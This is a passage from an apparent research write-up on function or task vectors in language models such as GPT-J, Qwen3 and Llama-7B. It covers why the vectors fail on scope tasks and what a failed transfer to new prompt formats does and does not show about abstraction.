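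Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may do poorly on scope because answers of several words are hard to induce, or because the models don't learn the concept of scope from the examples. Length can't be the only problem, since the vectors also did poorly when the answer was a single word. The second explanation is plausible for GPT-J, which did little better than the simple rule in one format and much worse in the others. Limiting the test to sentences the model solved doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model can get a sentence right by using a shortcut.

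Qwen3 beat the simple rule by 20 points when copying out the scope and by 14 when adding brackets, so it had learned something about scope that its vectors did not carry. The experiment can't show whether a better vector would have carried it.

### What a failed transfer rules out

A vector's failure on French prompts or multiple-choice questions may show that it depends on the surface form of its source, but only if the model can do the task in the new setting and the vector works in the old one. A vector extracted in the new setting should also work there when inserted in the same way. Without this last check, the original vector may have failed because no insertion works in that setting, as with function vectors in Gemma 3.

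If all three conditions hold, the failure shows that this particular vector is specific to the setting it came from. The model may still use a shared representation of the task in both settings. The vector could contain that representation along with a trace of the old format that makes the answer wrong, or the shared representation could be at another token or layer.

Researchers could partly test this by training a single vector to produce opposites in both open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, then testing it on new words. Success would show that one vector can trigger the task in both formats, but not that the model produces this vector when it reads demonstrations. If training failed even after a thorough search over layers and strengths, that would be the best available evidence that a single vector is not enough.

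Even that would not be evidence against abstraction. With demonstrations, Llama-7B switched the case of letters with an accuracy of 1.00 in both directions, so it represented the rule in some form. A rule may be spread over several tokens and layers and still apply to any word in any format. Conversely, a single vector can be compact and easy to move without containing a rule, for example if it only favours the word "not".
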